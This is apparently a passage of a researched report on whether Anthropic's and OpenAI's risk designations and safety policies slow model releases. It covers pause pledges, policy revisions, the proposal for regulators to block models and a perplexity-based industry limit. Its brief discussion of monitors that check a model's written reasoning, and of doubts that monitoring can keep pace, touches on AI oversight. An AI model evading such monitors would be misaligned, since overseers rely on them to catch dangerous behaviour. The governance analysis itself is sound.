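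## Are risk designations supposed to slow releases?

Neither company designed its risk designations to slow releases. Both promised to have certain safeguards ready before releasing a dangerous model, so they would have to delay a release if the safeguards weren't ready. The value of that promise is more disputed, because each company writes its own requirements, judges whether it has met them, and can change them.

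### The pause pledge of 2023

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it was developing them faster than it could meet the safety level they required. "Scaling" meant making models more capable with more computing power or better algorithms, so the pledge covered training as well as release. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls this pledge perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

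In the version that applied when Claude Opus 4 came out, Anthropic similarly said it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk "below acceptable levels".

Neither wording specifies how quickly a company should release models. A company that starts work on its safeguards ten months early and launches on the planned day has kept the pledge in full. In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic said it had designed the system to encourage useful applications and progress on safety as well as to target catastrophic risk. The threat of a pause was mainly an incentive to build the safeguards.

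### OpenAI's requirement and its exception

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) has a similar rule that a model rated High must have sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It promises in that case to:

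- confirm rigorously that the risks have actually changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- assess that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards at a more protective level

A rival's release would make the third condition easier to meet. If another company put out a downloadable model that could guide a novice through making a virus, OpenAI could argue that loosening its own safeguards would add little risk because novices already had this help. OpenAI would also decide whether that argument holds. So far, it has kept treating its flagship models as High, so it has evidently not used the exception to drop its biological safeguards.

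OpenAI also expected releases to speed up. In the same document, it said that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major training run, and that it was building automated tests to keep up.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed the general pledge to pause. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call this version the policy's most significant update yet. Some press coverage was harsher, such as PC Gamer's article *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

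Anthropic divided the policy into measures it will take regardless of what its rivals do and stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry. It says it "cannot commit to following" the stricter measures on its own.

| | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic promise | Keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable, whatever rivals do | Carry out the company's own plans; recommend more for the industry |
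| If safeguards aren't ready | Don't train or deploy | Delay in two specified situations |
| Models that could help make known biological weapons | ASL-3 protections | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |
| More dangerous models | Higher safety levels, largely undefined | Arguments for safety, with no fixed list of controls |

Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could dramatically speed up AI research. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and Anthropic will delay until its own are as good. It does not promise to delay in a close race with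 a competitor that lacks strong safety measures, which is probably when the temptation to cut corners would be greatest.

The change is smaller for biology than the headlines suggested. If Anthropic finished a model that could help make known weapons before its classifiers were ready, it would have to wait to keep its promise of ASL-3 protections. But it no longer explicitly pledges to wait, and a model's skill in biology doesn't trigger either of the two delays it does promise.

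One of Anthropic's three reasons for the rewrite was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Quick biology tests could no longer show whether the risk was low or high, and stronger models are available by the time laboratory studies finish. Anthropic had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act because the evidence was so uncertain.

Another reason was that the US federal government had made little progress on AI safety. Anthropic also feared that no company could meet the highest safety levels alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that describes the top standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

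Anthropic also worried that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It removed the pledge even though it conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic could have kept the pledge and defined the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it said that would undermine the spirit of the policy. Removing the pledge openly was more honest, though it leaves outsiders with less to hold the company to.

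In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate. In the July version of its policy, it said it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases the policy doesn't cover. That autumn it voluntarily paused in this way when it postponed a training run.

### Is shipping on time a success?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, aimed to launch on time. While Anthropic was finishing the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, he told Perrigo, "We really don't want to impact customers." The company was trying to prepare in advance. A policy that forbids releasing a model without safeguards gives the company a commercial reason to finish them on time, because it will lose customers if they are late. Kaplan also thought a company could improve safety practices across the industry if it restrained itself without losing money.

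Anthropic's review of its policy's first two and a half years partly supports him. The company credits the policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers, and says it put ASL-3 in place "at reasonable costs". OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one, and some companies built similar classifiers for biological weapons. Anthropic is assessing its own policy here, but the classifiers exist, and it's hard to see why a company would pay for a filter that annoys customers unless it felt some obligation to.

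Release dates can't settle whether Kaplan was right. He was aiming for an unbroken release schedule, and if releases had slowed, he could have said that the safeguards were late and Anthropic had kept its word by waiting. Stronger evidence against his view would be that Anthropic had launched a model without the promised safeguards, weakened the promise to meet a launch date, or relied on safeguards that didn't work.

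Anthropic had ASL-3 safeguards in place for Opus 4, but only after narrowing the security standard eight days earlier. OpenAI's full production safeguards on GPT-6.2 held up in SecureBio's tests, but that result covers only one company and one kind of request.

Unlike an on-time launch, a delay would at least have shown that a company was willing to lose sales to follow its own rule. The clearest example so far is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI held back for some weeks because of its cybersecurity abilities. No biological designation has provided an equally clear example.

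### A rule the company can rewrite

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic has basically given up on hard barriers to releasing models. He expects it to make "reasonable-to-us arguments" instead and decide that the benefits are large enough. He also thinks Anthropic changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. If he is right, a designation in practice permits a release, because the company can adjust the conditions for a launch it already intends to make.

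Perrigo raised a similar concern in 2025. He pointed out that Anthropic judged its own compliance, could change or drop the policy at will, and risked only its reputation by breaking it.

The timing of Anthropic's revisions is the best evidence for this view:

| Revision | Change | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full testing every six months instead of every three | After Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late |
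| 31 March 2025 | Dropped the promise to define tests for the next safety level before developing models at the current one | 52 days before Opus 4 launched under ASL-3 |
| 14 May 2025 | Excluded more insiders from the security standard | 8 days before Opus 4 |
| 24 February 2026 | Removed the general pause pledge | Less than two months before Opus 4.7 |
| 26 May 2026 | Redefined CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons | 14 days before Fable 5 |

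Anthropic has a reasonable explanation for most of these changes. It found, for example, that testing every three months left teams too little time to improve their methods. But a company under commercial pressure could find a reasonable explanation for almost any change, and Anthropic made several of these changes just before a requirement would have applied.

The last revision is less suspicious than its timing makes it look. The new definition requires a larger contribution from the model, but the weapon can be less destructive. Version 3.0 counted only weapons with potential for damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, while the new definition also counts weapons about as harmful as COVID-19. Anthropic also launched Fable 5 with a much wider biology block, and wider coverage is the main safeguard that crossing CB-2 would have required.

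People disagreed about how binding the policy had ever been. Someone at Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity, pointed out that the company could always revise it and had warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals didn't share them. The writer accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had irrevocably bound itself. A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied that Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding in that way more than a dozen times.

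Anthropic's board must approve revisions after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its mission, and Anthropic publishes the changes. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports. These checks still leave the final say inside the company. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the trust elects a majority of the board, but the founders control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters and can overrule the trust with employees' support.

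Anthropic also depends on frequent releases. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the company's draft share prospectus ties customer usage, and so revenue, to new models. Anthropic calls a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier". *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* (NDTV Profit) reports that the company also tells investors it regularly makes judgment calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. It is difficult to make those calls impartially when the company's revenue depends on releases.

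The risk that stands out in press accounts of Anthropic's IPO filing is that models could develop too fast for safety work to keep up, rather than that safety work could delay products. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports Anthropic's warning that it might be unable to put adequate safety measures in place. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* connects this warning to the possibility that AI systems could build their successors.

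Still, designations have done more than permit releases. Anthropic could have avoided many complaints by choosing a narrower biology block for Fable 5, and OpenAI could have launched Astra earlier. A company can follow a rule to its own disadvantage even when it could change the rule. Mowshowitz's side has a good reply: these rules have been tested in biology only where the burden of following them was manageable. Anthropic says this was true of ASL-3 but might not be true of higher levels.

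### Giving regulators the power to block models

Dario Amodei now argues that voluntary commitments are not enough. According to Mathur, he wrote in his essay of 30 November 2026 that even if most developers followed safety standards, one that didn't could put the public at risk. In biology, for example, a would-be attacker whom Claude refuses can try another company's model.

Amodei wants companies to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside testers would then examine the model, and regulators could block its training, internal use or sale if they found the risks unacceptable. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. He also wants a law against training or deploying models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

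Amodei's plan goes much further than existing law. Anthropic describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice as requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks. Under the plan, someone outside the company could reject the result.

Competition is his strongest argument. If a company leads its US rivals by three months, a six-week pause uses up nearly half its lead. A law that made every US company pause would remove that disadvantage, but it wouldn't bind Chinese developers, whose models Amodei estimates are six to twelve months behind. A national regulator could slow US companies for a while, but a longer slowdown would need some agreement with China.

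The release record fits Amodei's claim that voluntary designations don't slow a race, but not the stronger claim, which Wang and Soni attribute to some analysts and experts, that no leading lab would slow down if doing so might help a rival. Anthropic held Claude Mythos back for about four months, and OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. Amodei could reply that occasional pauses are a poor substitute for a rule, especially since a company can pause most easily when it is ahead. thezvi reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators on its own but won't otherwise limit the pace of frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too.

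Regulators with the power to block releases might not delay models with biological risks much either. If companies had their safeguards ready and regulators approved them promptly, models would come out on the same dates as now. The effect would depend on whether regulators had to prove danger or companies had to prove safety, which a test of "unacceptable" risk doesn't specify. Anthropic has said that it can't make a strong case that its models' biological risk is low, or that it is high. A regulator that had to prove danger would therefore seldom block a model, while one that required proof of safety might block nearly all the strongest ones.

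Regulators would also need to act quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a whole day to say hello. The US government can move fast when it wants to, as it did with the export-control directive on Fable 5. But its reasons for that directive were unclear, and companies could hardly prepare for a regulator that acted the same way.

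Amodei's most direct proposal for slowing development is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a significantly more capable new model for research on future models. Anthropic took 383 days to get from Opus 4 to Fable 5, so adding the full wait would lengthen that interval by 16 to 23%. The real effect would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying voluntarily would add less than 4%.

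### Limits shared by rival companies

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on 22 November 2026 that developers agree on limits they won't cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports that Sam Altman backed the idea and called Pachocki's essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

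The limits would rely partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text. To calculate it, OpenAI gives the model text that it didn't see in training and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

*log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N]*

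Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gives each correct token. A lower score means better predictions. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists several scores and the abilities OpenAI saw at each. The middle column converts each score into a typical probability for the correct token (the geometric mean), assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

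| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 could reason usefully step by step |
| 0.76 | 47% | An upgraded model began solving long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Not yet known |

Pachocki expects new abilities in the last range but says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. A designation like High depends on someone thinking of a danger and writing tests for it. A perplexity limit would stop development at a set level of general ability, even if nobody had identified a particular danger.

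Pachocki's proposed limit would also be much more likely to cause a delay than ASL-3 or High treatment, which called for safeguards that a company could plan, staff and finish. He wants developers to wait for a research advance, such as a successor to the monitors that now check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He doubts that progress in monitoring will keep up with improvements in training, which he thinks could come in an avalanche as soon as 2027. If he is right, companies that kept to the limit would have to wait, however well they had prepared.

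According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, and Microsoft's AI chief says that different labs' scores aren't directly comparable. The second problem is more serious for a shared limit, because a score depends on the test text and on how a model divides it into tokens, and only 0.08 separates GPT-3.5 from GPT-4. A lab could appear to cross the limit because it chose an easier text, or to be safely short of it because it chose a harder one. A common test run by an independent tester would solve much of this.

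Labs would also have to keep to the agreement when a competitor didn't. OpenAI's framework already lets the company loosen its requirements in roughly that situation. Pachocki hasn't named a first limit or a date for one, so his proposal isn't yet holding back any model.
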